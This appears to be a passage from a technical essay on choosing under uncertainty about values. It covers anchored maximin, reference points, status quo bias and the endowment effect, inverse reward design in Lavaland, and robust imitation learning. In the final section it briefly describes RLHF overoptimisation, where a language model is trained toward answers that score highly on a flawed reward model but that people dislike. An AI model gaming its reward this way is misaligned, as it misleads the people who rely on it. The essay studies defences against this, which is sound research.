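The policymaker also cannot settle the matter by discarding clearly inferior rules. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the data do not determine whether the policy's effect is positive or negative, no rule does at least as well as another in every state and better in at least one. If the range of possible effects is wide enough, minimax regret has infinitely many solutions, and these can recommend quite different actions on the same data.

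### Loosening the rule

The most direct remedy is to use a smaller hypothesis set, which helps only if no weighting of the remaining hypotheses makes the baseline optimal. In the table with P and Q, dropping $u_2$ leaves P with a lowest gain of 4. The hypotheses a designer has to drop are the ones that gave the baseline its advantage, so she has an incentive to find them implausible. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic similarly excludes possibilities judged implausible. Sunstein points out that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must have some idea of its probability.

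Evidence can justify a smaller set without this awkwardness. In Manski's school example, 90% of the pupils in the new programme complete their first year, so the average can no longer be below 0.9 or above 3.9. But evidence is usually combined with assumptions, and conclusions become less credible as those assumptions get stronger, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. If the designers drop the correct hypothesis, nothing limits the agent's loss.

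A *soft minimum* keeps every hypothesis but lets good results under some of them partly make up for losses under others. With $n$ hypotheses, one such formula is

$$-\frac{1}{k}\,\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-k\,g_i(\pi)}\Bigr).$$

The result is close to the lowest gain when $k$ is large and close to the plain average when $k$ is near zero. Option P, with gains of 4 and −2, scores above the baseline if $k$ is less than about 0.24 and below it otherwise. The agent is no longer guaranteed to avoid a loss, but if an option scores at least zero, its loss under any hypothesis is at most $\log(n)/k$.

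The soft minimum does not help when the set contains only $v$ and $-v$, because it is never higher than the average gain, which is zero for every option. The soft minimum also depends on how the designers list the hypotheses. Listing a hypothesis twice doubles its weight in the formula but does not change the ordinary minimum.

Adding a small weight $\varepsilon$ on a task goal, as in the variant of the shutdown proposal, can lead the agent to leave the baseline even when both $v$ and $-v$ are among the hypotheses. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and a plan gains 500 at the task but changes $v$ by 3, its worst-case score is −3 + 5 = 2, so the agent prefers it to the baseline. But a plan that gains a million at the task could lose up to 10,000 under some hypothesis before the agent would prefer the baseline, so a designer who wants a fixed limit on such losses has to cap the task utility.

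*Be Considerate* (2021) is about an agent that has its own task reward but is unsure how others value the results of its actions. One of its proposals adds the lowest of the possible values to the agent's reward, to help avoid rare disasters. Another weights each possible value function by its probability and counts losses relative to the starting state, but not improvements. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are equally likely and doing nothing preserves the starting state, option A in the four-option example has an expected loss of 1. An agent that gives its own reward equal weight will then choose A over doing nothing if A increases that reward by more than 1. Under anchored maximin, neither a large task reward nor the low probability of a hypothesis could make the agent choose an option with a possible loss over doing nothing.

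### Learning before acting

Of the remedies, only learning can raise the lowest gain, as in the earlier example of a signal that is right 75% of the time. In the table, options X and Y each gain 5 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, and Z is the compromise.

| Policy | Expected gain if $u_1$ is correct | Expected gain if $u_2$ is correct | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 0 |
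| Coin toss between X and Y | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Follow the signal | 3.75 | 3.75 | **3.75** |

Following the signal is better than the compromise, Z, as long as the signal is right more than 60% of the time. But the guaranteed 3.75 is only an expected gain. One time in four the signal is wrong and the agent gains nothing, while Z would have given it 3 for certain. The agent also has to commit to its plan in advance. If it applies the rule afresh after the signal points to $u_1$, it goes back to Z, because the signal hasn't ruled out $u_2$ and the lowest gain from X is still 0.

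A signal can help even when the hypotheses are $v$ and $-v$. Suppose one action gains 1 under $v$ and loses 1 under $-v$, and another does the opposite. If the signal is right 75% of the time, an agent that follows it has an expected gain of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 under both hypotheses. If only the first action is available, the agent can at best act when the signal points to $v$. This gains 0.75 under $v$ but loses 0.25 under $-v$, so the agent does nothing. The baseline is then the best option under $-v$, and no signal can give a departure from it a positive expected gain. For the same reason, Montiel Olea and colleagues' policymaker can ignore the data. To depart from the baseline, the agent would need evidence strong enough to remove $-v$ from the set.

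Often the only way to get such evidence is to depart from the baseline. In the school example, a district using minimax regret enrols 32.5% of pupils at first. As results come in, it raises the share to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%, when the programme's average turns out to be 3.1 grades. Under anchored maximin, the district enrols nobody, so the range stays at 0 to 4 and it never learns that the programme is better. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, counts this lost learning as a cost of privileging the status quo.

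The X-pox case is different because doing nothing isn't the best option in either state. If the disease arrives in two waves, the agency can give each drug to half of the first wave, see which patients survive, and give everyone in the second wave the drug that works. Anchored maximin ranks this experiment above doing nothing because the experiment saves half of the first wave and all of the second, whichever drug is effective.

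## How caution about values produces a bias towards the status quo

People often ask for more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. Economists call this gap the *endowment effect*, and they usually explain it by *loss aversion*, the idea that a loss weighs more than an equal gain. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) instead explains it by a rule close to anchored maximin. In its model, Cautious Utility, a person has several utility functions because she is unsure how much different goods are worth to her. She judges every change from the status quo by whichever function makes it look worst.

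### Measuring the worst case in money

The options in the model are changes. Gaining $3 and giving up two mugs is the change (3, −2), and keeping the status quo is (0, 0). Every utility function $v$ in the person's set $W$ gives the status quo a value of zero. For a lottery $p$ over changes, the *monetary certainty equivalent* $c(p, v)$ is the sure amount of money that $v$ ranks equal to the lottery:

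$$E_p[v] = v\bigl(c(p,v),\,0,\dots,0\bigr).$$

The person values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts,

$$V(p) = \inf_{v \in W} c(p, v),$$

where "inf" is just the minimum if $W$ is finite.

Measuring in money also fixes the scale, which remains arbitrary if we only subtract a baseline. Multiplying $v$ by 10 multiplies both the lottery's expected utility and the utility of every sum of money by 10, so the lottery is still worth the same sum.

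In the four-option example, suppose each extra dollar is worth 2 under $u_1$ and 0.25 under $u_2$. The gains over doing nothing are then as follows.

| Option | Gain under $u_1$, in dollars | Gain under $u_2$, in dollars | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 6 | −8 | −8 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | **3** |

The agent now picks C instead of B, and multiplying $u_2$ by 10 no longer affects the choice. A is still unacceptable, whatever the units.

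The choice between B and C now depends on $u_1$, the hypothesis on which money is worth more. When a dollar is worth a lot, other gains are worth fewer dollars, so hypotheses of this kind tend to give the minimum.

The ranking of options can depend on the unit used to measure their value. Suppose a person is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2, and can have either a mug or $1.50. If she measures in dollars, the mug's lowest value is $1, so she takes the money. If she measures in mugs, $1.50 is worth either 1.5 mugs or 0.75 of a mug, so its lowest value is 0.75 and she takes the mug. Whichever good serves as the unit has an advantage, because all her utility functions agree on its value and considering the worst case never lowers it.

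Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that using money as the yardstick makes a difference. Another yardstick would serve equally well only if the person had no doubt about its exchange rate with money, as with dollars and euros. They also assume that, under every utility function in the set, some sum of money could make up for any change. This is reasonable for mugs, but it fails under a moral theory on which no payment makes up for killing someone, or under a hypothesis that gives money no value. To use this method, a designer would need some good that can be traded against everything else under every value hypothesis.

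### Buying and selling a mug

Suppose $W$ contains two functions of money $x_1$ and mugs $x_2$:

$$v_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad v_2 = x_1 + 2x_2.$$

A mug is worth $1 under $v_1$ and $2 under $v_2$. If the person buys a mug for $z$ dollars, the change is worth $1 - z$ under $v_1$ and $2 - z$ under $v_2$. The lower value is $1 - z$, so the most she will pay is $1. If she owns a mug and sells it for $r$ dollars, the change is worth $r - 1$ or $r - 2$. The lower value is $r - 2$, so the least she will accept is $2. At any price in between, she won't trade in either direction:

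| Change from the status quo | Value under $v_1$ | Value under $v_2$ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a mug for $1.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Sell a mug for $1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The gap between her prices comes from using the lowest value of a mug when she buys and the highest when she sells, not from loss aversion. Under each function, losing a mug is exactly as bad as gaining one is good, and she is indifferent to a coin toss that wins or loses her the same amount of money. An incautious person, who judged each change by the function that made it look best, would pay up to $2 for a mug and sell it for as little as $1, so a trader could make a dollar each time he sold her a mug and bought it back.

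The result extends beyond this example. In Cautious Utility, the buying price is the lowest of the buying prices under the separate functions, and the selling price is the highest of the selling prices. If the set of functions is symmetric between gains and losses, the selling price is never below the buying price. The selling price is strictly higher whenever two of the functions assign the good different values, and widening the range of possible values increases the ratio between the two prices.

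The same caution can make a person refuse to swap one good for another. If a mug is worth $2 and a chocolate bar $1 under one function, and the reverse holds under the other, swapping either for the other could lose her $1, so she keeps whichever she has. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) describes an experiment of this kind, which Jack Knetsch published in 1989. About half of the participants with a free choice between two goods picked the first, but about 90% of those given the first at the outset kept it. Other researchers have since criticised how such experiments are run.

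Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues argue that taking the worst of several functions need not be too pessimistic, because the set contains only functions the person takes seriously, and a small set can represent mild pessimism. For example, she might value a mug at $1.50 but give 20% weight to the possibility that it is worth $1 or $2. Her range is then $1.40 to $1.60. But she is no longer guaranteed to avoid a loss under the original two functions. If she pays $1.40 and the mug is worth only $1 to her, she loses 40 cents.

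### Evidence from prices and gambles

If doubt about values causes the endowment effect, the effect should be larger for unfamiliar goods. In a 2002 review of 45 studies, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found that the ratio of selling price to buying price was highest for public goods and other goods that people don't buy in markets, lower for ordinary private goods, and lowest in experiments with forms of money. Loss aversion can explain this pattern only if we also assume that losing something hurts more when it is unfamiliar.

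Information about prices should also affect the gap. Suppose the person with the mug learns that other people value mugs at $1.50, and gives their opinion a weight of 50%. Her range narrows from $1–$2 to $1.25–$1.75. If she instead hears that others value mugs at $4, and is unsure whether to give that a weight of 20% or 80%, her range widens to $1.60–$3.60. Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick found both patterns in experiments in 2012. The endowment effect shrank sharply when they told people about a market price between the usual buying and selling prices, and it grew when the market price was above or below that range. John List found that experienced traders show much less of the effect for goods they often trade.

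Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, tested the standard explanation directly. If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, people who dislike gambles with possible losses should also have a larger gap between their prices. The researchers surveyed 4,000 American adults in three samples and questioned most of the first sample again about six months later. (The paper has an author in common with the one that introduced Cautious Utility.)

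Participants gave buying and selling prices for two lottery tickets by choosing from lists of offers that could affect their pay. One ticket had an even chance of paying 10,000 points, worth about $10, or nothing. The researchers used lottery tickets because a person could be averse to losing mugs but not money, in which case finding no correlation would prove little. On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value when selling and offered 68% when buying.

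The surveys measured loss aversion in three ways. The first estimated it from ten choices between gambles and sure amounts, with each question tailored to earlier answers. The second used the largest loss a person would risk on a coin toss with a fixed gain. The third used the sure amount a person valued the same as a coin toss between a gain and a loss of equal size. Their correlations with the ratio of selling price to buying price were −0.03, −0.07 and −0.40. The standard explanation predicts a positive correlation, but the first two are indistinguishable from zero and the third is negative. Chapman and colleagues suspect that the question's format produced the third result, because naming a sure amount in place of a gamble resembles selling the gamble.

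Noise in the answers could hide a real correlation, but for the last two measures the researchers corrected for it by using two versions of each question. The results vary between groups. The correlation was 0.21 among the 47 people in the top 5% on an intelligence test, using one measure of loss aversion and the difference between the prices, and 0.15 among students at the University of Pittsburgh. An earlier study of students at Brown University and one of non-students in Germany also found positive correlations, but a representative German survey found none. Loss aversion may therefore explain some of the effect in some groups.

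The same surveys raise problems for Cautious Utility. Although 58% of participants asked more for a ticket than they would pay, 30% asked less, which the symmetric version of the model rules out. The price lists were coarse, so the true share who asked less could be as low as 15%. But 65% of those who asked less for one ticket also did so for the other, so the pattern was probably not just carelessness.

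Buying and selling prices were also almost unrelated across people, with a correlation of −0.11. In the symmetric model, a person's selling price is $m + w$ and her buying price is $m - w$, where $m$ is the middle of her range of values and $w$ is half its width. The covariance of the two prices across people is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(m + w,\; m - w) = \operatorname{Var}(m) - \operatorname{Var}(w).$$

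This is close to zero only if people differ about as much in how unsure they are as in how highly they value the ticket. That could be true, but the model gives no reason to expect it. Chapman and colleagues make a similar objection to loss aversion, which can produce a weak correlation only if two opposite effects happen to cancel.

Cautious Utility also accounts for a preference for sure sums over gambles, because all the functions assign the same value to a sure sum but may assign different values to a gamble. The model does not fit people who gamble on unlikely gains while insuring against unlikely losses. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that researchers have not yet tested it as rigorously as rival models.

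### Bewley's inertia rule

An agent can be biased towards the status quo without ranking every pair of options. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva 2008) traces this idea to the economist Truman Bewley. In 1986, Bewley proposed that people who can't settle on one set of probabilities may be unable to compare some options. His *inertia* assumption is that such a person keeps the status quo unless another option is better under every set of probabilities she considers.

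If we replace probabilities with value hypotheses, Bewley's rule lets the agent switch from doing nothing to B or C, but not to A. Like Bossert and Suzumura's conditions, it doesn't determine whether the agent should choose B or C. It also gives no guidance when the agent can't keep the status quo and none of the remaining options is better than the others under every hypothesis.

Cautious Utility permits the same departures from the status quo as Bewley's rule, apart from ties, because the lowest certainty equivalent is positive only if all of them are. But it also ranks all the options. Other ways to complete Bewley's rule can lead to different choices. The averages in the table give the two hypotheses equal weight and use the original units.

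| Rule | Choice among N, A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Bewley's inertia rule | B or C |
| Anchored maximin | B |
| Unanimous improvements only, then highest average gain | C |
| Highest average gain, with no restriction | A |

Ortoleva derives a rule like the third from assumptions about how people choose. In his model, the agent leaves the status quo only for an option with higher expected utility under every probability distribution in a set. If several options qualify, she ranks them as she would if there were no status quo. In one version she uses a single distribution for this ranking, and in another she uses the worst-case expected utility over a smaller set. A designer could do the same with value hypotheses, using a wide set to rule out losses and a narrower one to choose among the remaining options. Far-fetched hypotheses could still rule out an option, but would not affect the choice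 among those that passed.

Masatlioglu and Ok develop a similar model without probabilities. The status quo restricts which options a person will consider, and she maximises one utility function among those. Under a stronger assumption about status quo bias, she considers only options that do well on several criteria at once. In this model, a person can favour the status quo without asking more to sell a good than she would pay to buy it.

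Both models assume that a status quo that is clearly worse than the alternatives doesn't affect the choice between them. Masatlioglu and Ok give the example of someone who has job offers in Boston and San Diego and will be homeless if she declines both. Her default of homelessness seems irrelevant to which offer she prefers. They admit that the assumption is less convincing if her default is a job in New York, because that job might affect how she compares the two cities even if she is sure to leave it.

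Anchored maximin violates this assumption. The agent prefers B to C when it measures gains relative to doing nothing. If the baseline is instead an option worth 22 under $u_1$ and 0 under $u_2$, B's gains are 2 and 6 and C's are 4 and 5, so the agent prefers C. Changing the baseline reverses the agent's preference even though B and C are both better than either baseline under both hypotheses.

A bias towards the status quo can also outweigh a dislike of unknown odds. Ortoleva cites an experiment by Roca and colleagues (2006) in which people given a bet with unknown odds tended to keep it even when they could swap it for one with known odds. Suppose the original bet's chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, while the replacement's is one half. Under raw maximin, the replacement is better, because its lowest possible chance of winning is one half rather than 0. Measured from the original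 bet, however, swapping could lower the chance of winning by as much as one half, so under anchored maximin the original bet is better.

### When each choice becomes the next baseline

If an agent's baseline moves to its new status quo after every choice, as a person's might after she buys a mug, the order of its opportunities can affect where it ends up. Suppose the agent starts by doing nothing and can switch only to C. It switches, because C gains 6 under $u_1$ and 1 under $u_2$. If B then becomes available, the agent stays with C, because switching to B would lose 2 under $u_1$. If B had come first, the agent would have taken B and later refused C, because C is worse than B under $u_2$.

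This *path dependence* makes the agent do worse by its own standard. From the original baseline it prefers B to C, but once it has accepted C it won't switch to B. An agent that knew B was coming could avoid this by comparing whole plans with the original baseline. It would then turn down C and wait for B.

A moving baseline could also lead an agent to regret its choices. Sagi (2006), in *Anchored preference relations*, proposes a condition to rule this out. If someone chooses one of two prospects and it becomes her new reference point, she should not then wish she had chosen the other.

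For example, a person violates the condition if she values a gain of $x$ dollars at $\sqrt{x}$ and a loss of $x$ dollars at $-2\sqrt{x}$, and values a pen at 1 if she gains it and −2 if she loses it. Starting with neither, she can have $100 and a pen, worth 10 + 1 = 11, or $120, worth about 10.95. She takes the $100 and the pen. From her new reference point, giving up the pen for another $20 is worth about 4.47 − 2 = 2.47, so she wishes she had taken the $120. Giving losses twice the weight of gains doesn't prevent this regret, because the extra $20 is worth about 4.47 from her new reference point but only about 0.95 when added to a gain of $100.

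Sagi shows that many models violate the condition, including cumulative prospect theory, the leading model of loss aversion. Any reference-dependent theory also violates it if a small change can always make the person better off and every indifference surface is smooth. In the mug example, the indifference curve through the status quo has a kink, because the person pays $1 to gain a mug but needs $2 to give one up.

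Anchored maximin satisfies the condition. Suppose the agent picks $y$ over $z$ from some baseline, and $y$ then becomes the new baseline. The agent would now strictly prefer $z$ only if $z$ were better than $y$ under every hypothesis. But then $z$'s lowest gain over the first baseline would have been higher than $y$'s, and the agent would have picked $z$.

This proof assumes that each hypothesis values outcomes the same way whatever the baseline. In Cautious Utility, the functions apply to changes, so the values they give to outcomes can depend on the starting point. This makes no difference when the functions are linear, as in the mug example, but regret is possible when they are curved. The person with the pen would still regret her choice if her set contained only a utility function that gives gains and losses equal weight, which Cautious Utility allows.

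Events the agent did not choose can also move the baseline. The person with the mug would refuse to sell it for $1.50, since it might be worth $2 to her. Suppose someone steals it, and a shop sells the same mug for $1.50. If her baseline is now having no mug, she won't replace it, because it might be worth only $1. If she still measures from owning the mug, going without one could mean a loss of $2, while replacing it means a loss of $1.50 under both functions, so she buys it.

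## Reference points for a robot that doubts its reward function

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the zero-point problem while building a planner for Alice's robot. Their method, *inverse reward design*, uses the reward function Alice wrote to infer which ones she might have wanted, and the robot then plans for the worst case among them. Hadfield-Menell later said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021) that his first attempt at worst-case planning "totally failed" and that it took him a long time to work out why. Arbitrary constants in the inferred reward functions were determining the minimum more often than the rewards themselves did.

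### Inferring the reward from the proxy

Each path $\xi$ has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the numbers of dirt, grass and lava cells it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, and the path's reward is the weighted sum $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Alice chooses proxy weights $\tilde w$ and checks how the robot behaves on a training map.

The method assumes that she is more likely to choose a proxy if it produces good behaviour on that map, as judged by the true weights. Let $\bar\phi(v)$ be the average features of the robot's training paths when its proxy weights are $v$. If the true weights are $w$, the probability that Alice writes $\tilde w$ is

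$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \;=\; \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, w^\top \bar\phi(\tilde w)\bigr)}{\int \exp\bigl(\beta\, w^\top \bar\phi(v)\bigr)\,dv},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a better designer. Multiplying this by a prior over $w$ and normalising gives the posterior, which is the robot's distribution over the true weights. If the training map has no lava, the lava component of $\bar\phi$ is zero for every proxy, so the weight on lava drops out of the formula.

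The robot samples weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from the posterior and uses them as its hypothesis set. A larger sample tends to contain worse cases, so the sample size partly determines how cautious the robot is.

### Why the evidence doesn't fix the zero

Suppose we add the same list of numbers $\phi_0$ to the features of every path. The top of the fraction above is multiplied by $\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_0)$, and so is the bottom, so the posterior stays the same. But the worst-case planner now maximises

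$$\min_i \bigl[\,w_i^\top\phi(\xi) + w_i^\top\phi_0\,\bigr].$$

For each sample, the second term is a constant, like the 40 added to $u_2$ in the four-option example.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. Subtracting the second action's features from both leaves the second with only zeros, so it scores zero under every sampled reward function. The first action scores below zero under any sample that ranks it lower, so the robot picks the second action unless every sample ranks the first higher.

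Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 2 under one sampled reward function, and 1 and 4 under another. If the second action's features are the zero point, the first action scores 3 and −3 and the second scores 0 under both, so the robot picks the second because its worst case is better. If the first action's features are the zero point, the second action scores −3 and 3, and the robot picks the first.

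The researchers call this clearly undesirable, because the zeros in a feature encoding are usually arbitrary. Yet anchored maximin behaves the same way when its baseline is the action with zero features. Their remedy keeps this behaviour but has the designer choose the zero deliberately.

Hadfield-Menell (2021) adds in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that perfect inference would remove the problem, because the symmetries in the posterior would cancel out. This is true of averages but doesn't seem to be true of minimums. In the four-option example, suppose the hypothesis set contains every version of $u_1$ and $u_2$ with a constant between −100 and 100 added. Each option's lowest score falls by 100, so raw maximin still picks B, and it still picks A if we first add 40 to $u_2$. With no limit on the constants, every option's lowest score is minus infinity.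 Maximin therefore needs a reference point even when the posterior is perfect.

### Three candidates

With a reference point, the planner maximises

$$\min_i \bigl[\,w_i^\top\phi(\xi) - c_i\,\bigr],$$

where $c_i$ is the value of the reference point under sample $i$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three.

The first reference point is the *initial state*. Setting the features of the robot's starting cell to zero makes staying there worth zero under every sampled reward function. If the value of everything else varies widely across the samples, the robot stays in that cell or tries to.

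The second reference point is the *average training features*, $\bar\phi(\tilde w)$, which makes $c_i = w_i^\top\bar\phi(\tilde w)$. When in doubt, the robot tries to reproduce the mix of features it would see by following Alice's proxy on the training map.

The third is the *log normalising constant*,

$$c_i = \log \int \exp\bigl(w_i^\top\phi(\xi)\bigr)\,d\xi ,$$

which measures how much reward is available across all paths under sample $i$. The robot then looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every sample, but no particular behaviour is the default. If one path is much better than the rest under a sample, $c_i$ is close to that path's reward, and the rule works much like minimax regret. Applied to the four options, it gives lowest scores of about −12.0 for N, −4.4 for A, −8.0 for B and −6.0 for C, so it picks A, as minimax regret did.

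A small example shows how the three can differ. A robot can stay put, drive through lava to a target, or go around the lava for a penalty of 1. Reaching the target is worth 5. Of two sampled reward functions, one gives +10 for crossing the lava and the other gives −10. In training, the robot reached the target directly, for a reward of 5.

| Option | Reward if lava is good | Reward if lava is bad | Lowest, initial state | Lowest, training features | Lowest, log constant |
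|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −15.0 |
| Drive through lava | 15 | −5 | −5 | −10 | **−9.0** |
| Go round | 4 | 4 | **4** | **−1** | −11.0 |

With the log constant, the robot drives through the lava, because missing a possible reward of 15 counts as a bigger loss than hitting something harmful. With the other two reference points, it drives around the lava.

Those two reference points lead to the same choice here because the training behaviour is better than staying put by the same amount under both samples. If reaching the target were instead 2 worse than staying under the second sample, a robot that measures from its initial state would stay where it is, while one that measures from its training features would still go round the lava, because it would have gone to the target in training.

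### The comparison in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their robot in *Lavaland*, a set of grid maps based on Alice's example. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the robot's path touched lava.

The experiments used four versions of the problem. In the first, the robot has a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In the second, two sensors classify every training cell the same way, but on the test map one classifies lava as the target and the other classifies it as grass. Rewards based on either sensor fit Alice's proxy equally well, so the cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors classify as one.

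The last two versions have no lava feature. The robot receives 50 numbers for each cell, and their distribution depends on the terrain. In one version, Alice fits a reward function directly to these numbers, using examples of dirt, grass and target. In the other, she trains a classifier to recognise those three terrains and attaches rewards to its output. The cautious robot largely avoided lava in the first version. Both the cautious robot and a robot that followed the proxy literally did worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

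Before running this experiment, the researchers compared the reference points on the first two versions, and the average training features did best. The researchers think this is because the test maps resembled the training map apart from the lava, so the robot could usually find a path like the ones it took in training. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by varying how similar the maps were. Their measure also does not penalize a robot for being too cautious to reach the target. A robot that never left a safe starting cell would get a perfect score because it would never touch lava.

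The training features may also be a poor reference point when the robot can't reproduce them. Suppose lava blocks every route to the target. Under one sample, the target is worth 12 and the lava +10. Under the other, they are worth 5 and −10. In the worst case, staying put is 12 worse than reaching the target without crossing lava, and crossing the lava is 10 worse, so the robot crosses. But under the second sample, crossing is 5 worse than staying put. A robot that measured from its initial state would stay. The guarantee against losses requires a baseline that is available on the test map, as staying put is. The training behaviour may not be.

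### One minimum for the path, or one for each step

The designers also had to decide when to take the minimum. Leaving out the constants $c_i$ for brevity, the planner can score a whole path under each sample and keep the lowest total, or find the lowest reward at each step and add those up:

$$\min_i \sum_t w_i^\top\phi(s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t \min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's state at step $t$. This choice is separate from the choice of reference point, and the researchers tried all six combinations.

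Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar terrains. One sample values them at −5 and +5, and the other at +5 and −5. The path is worth 0 under both samples, so its whole-path minimum is 0. The per-step minimum totals −10, because it uses the first sample for the first terrain and the second sample for the second.

The per-step rule is maximin over a larger hypothesis set, in which the reward function can change from one step to the next. It is more conservative, since its score is never higher than the whole-path minimum. Planning is also easier because each state has a single pessimistic reward, which lets the robot use ordinary planning methods.

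In Lavaland, the per-step rule was much better than the whole-path rule at keeping the robot out of lava, and the choice of rule mattered more than the choice of reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that the rules differed so much because the sample of reward functions was small. The per-step rule needs each terrain's danger to be captured by at least one sample, while the whole-path rule needs a single sample that captures all the dangers.

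Suppose there are five unfamiliar terrains, and each sample has an independent 50% chance of penalising each one. With ten samples, there is a 99.5% chance that every terrain is penalised by at least one sample, but only a 27% chance that some sample penalises all five. If the researchers are right, part of the per-step rule's advantage comes from compensating for poor sampling, and that advantage might shrink with a better approximation of the posterior.

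### Unfamiliar good things

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. It drives around lava because some of the sampled reward functions penalise lava, and it would drive around a giant pot of gold for the same reason. They suggest the robot should ask its designer about such cases.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined cautious planning with questions of this kind. For each map, a simulated person chose which of several candidate reward functions produced the best behaviour. While the true weights were still uncertain, the robot tended to stay near its starting point and missed safe routes with high rewards, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success". Its performance improved abruptly once the answers had nearly settled the weights. When he introduced new features gradually, the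 robot needed about 40 rounds of inference to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start.

Liampas does not mention a reference point for his own planner. He tried the per-step minimum and a rule that subtracts the variance of the sampled rewards from their average, and the variance rule worked better. But it depends on the zero points too, because adding a constant to one reward function can move it closer to the others or further away. If we apply the variance rule to the four options, with equal weights and the variance subtracted in full, it picks doing nothing, but after we add 40 to $u_2$, it picks A.

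### Measuring from a demonstrator

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) use a human demonstrator as the reference point. They argue that a vacuum cleaner is too conservative if it avoids red flooring because it might be lava, but that a self-driving car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard. Their method therefore lets the user choose how cautious to be. It maximises a weighted combination of the overall average result and the average over the worst few per cent of the posterior. Putting all the weight on the overall average adds no extra caution.

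The result can be either the policy's total reward or its gain over the demonstrator:

$$w_i^\top\bigl(\mu_\pi - \mu_E\bigr).$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_E$ are the expected features of the policy and the demonstrator, with later steps counting for less. The choice makes no difference to the average, but it affects which reward functions are in the worst few per cent. As with anchored maximin, if the robot can copy the demonstrator, the best policy's worst-case average is at least zero, though that policy could still do worse than the demonstrator under some of the reward functions in that average.

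Brown and colleagues tested both versions on a grid with red and white cells. The robot saw one demonstration, which crossed only white cells on the way to an exit. It had no demonstration for the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out went through red cells. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and looked at the worst 5%.

At full caution, the robot that measured total reward took a shortcut through a red cell. Its worst cases included reward functions that made white cells costly too, so a long white route was risky. The robot that measured its gain over the demonstrator avoided red cells. The demonstrator had also crossed white cells, so their cost partly cancelled out, and red cells became the main risk. As the user put more weight on the average, this robot also began to take the shortcut.

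An earlier algorithm, LPAL, also measures from the demonstrator but uses a strict minimum. It also avoided the red cells, but because it tried to match the demonstrator's features exactly, its policy was highly random and didn't always reach the exit quickly.

The experiment shows that changing the reference point can change the route, but it doesn't establish which reference point is better, because Brown and colleagues compared the policies across the posterior instead of against a known true reward function. The version that measured gains had better worst-case gains, which it was designed to maximise.

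With a demonstrator baseline, the robot can still do better than the demonstrator where the posterior has little uncertainty, as *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains. If nearly all the sampled reward functions assign a feature positive value, the robot can seek it out more often than the demonstrator did. If the functions assign a feature conflicting values, the robot can match the demonstrator's use of it, so that the feature contributes nothing to the gain over the demonstrator under any of them.

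## Reference policies when values are learned from human comparisons

Language models usually learn about values from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to many of these choices and then train the language model to earn a high reward. The reward model may be badly wrong about answers unlike any that people compared, and training can then push the language model towards answers that score well but people dislike, which is called *overoptimisation*. One defence is to treat every reward model that fits the comparisons as a value hypothesis and choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them.

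### What comparisons reveal

The usual model of these choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person picks $y$ over $y'$ is

$$\sigma\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore does not change the probabilities. The constant can be different for each prompt, so a dataset with 60,000 prompts leaves 60,000 zero points undetermined.

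The model does fix the unit, because a difference of 1 always means a 73% chance that a person chooses the higher-valued option. If people's choices are equally noisy under every hypothesis, comparisons provide the common scale that preferences between lotteries lack. However, the unit measures how consistently people choose, which may not match how much the choice matters to them.

Suppose the four options in the earlier example are answers to one prompt, and N is the answer the language model gave before this training. Both $u_1$ and $u_2$ predict that people will usually prefer B and C to N, so a few comparisons of those answers may not rule out either function. Adding 40 to $u_2$ changes none of its predictions, but it changes the maximin choice from B to A.

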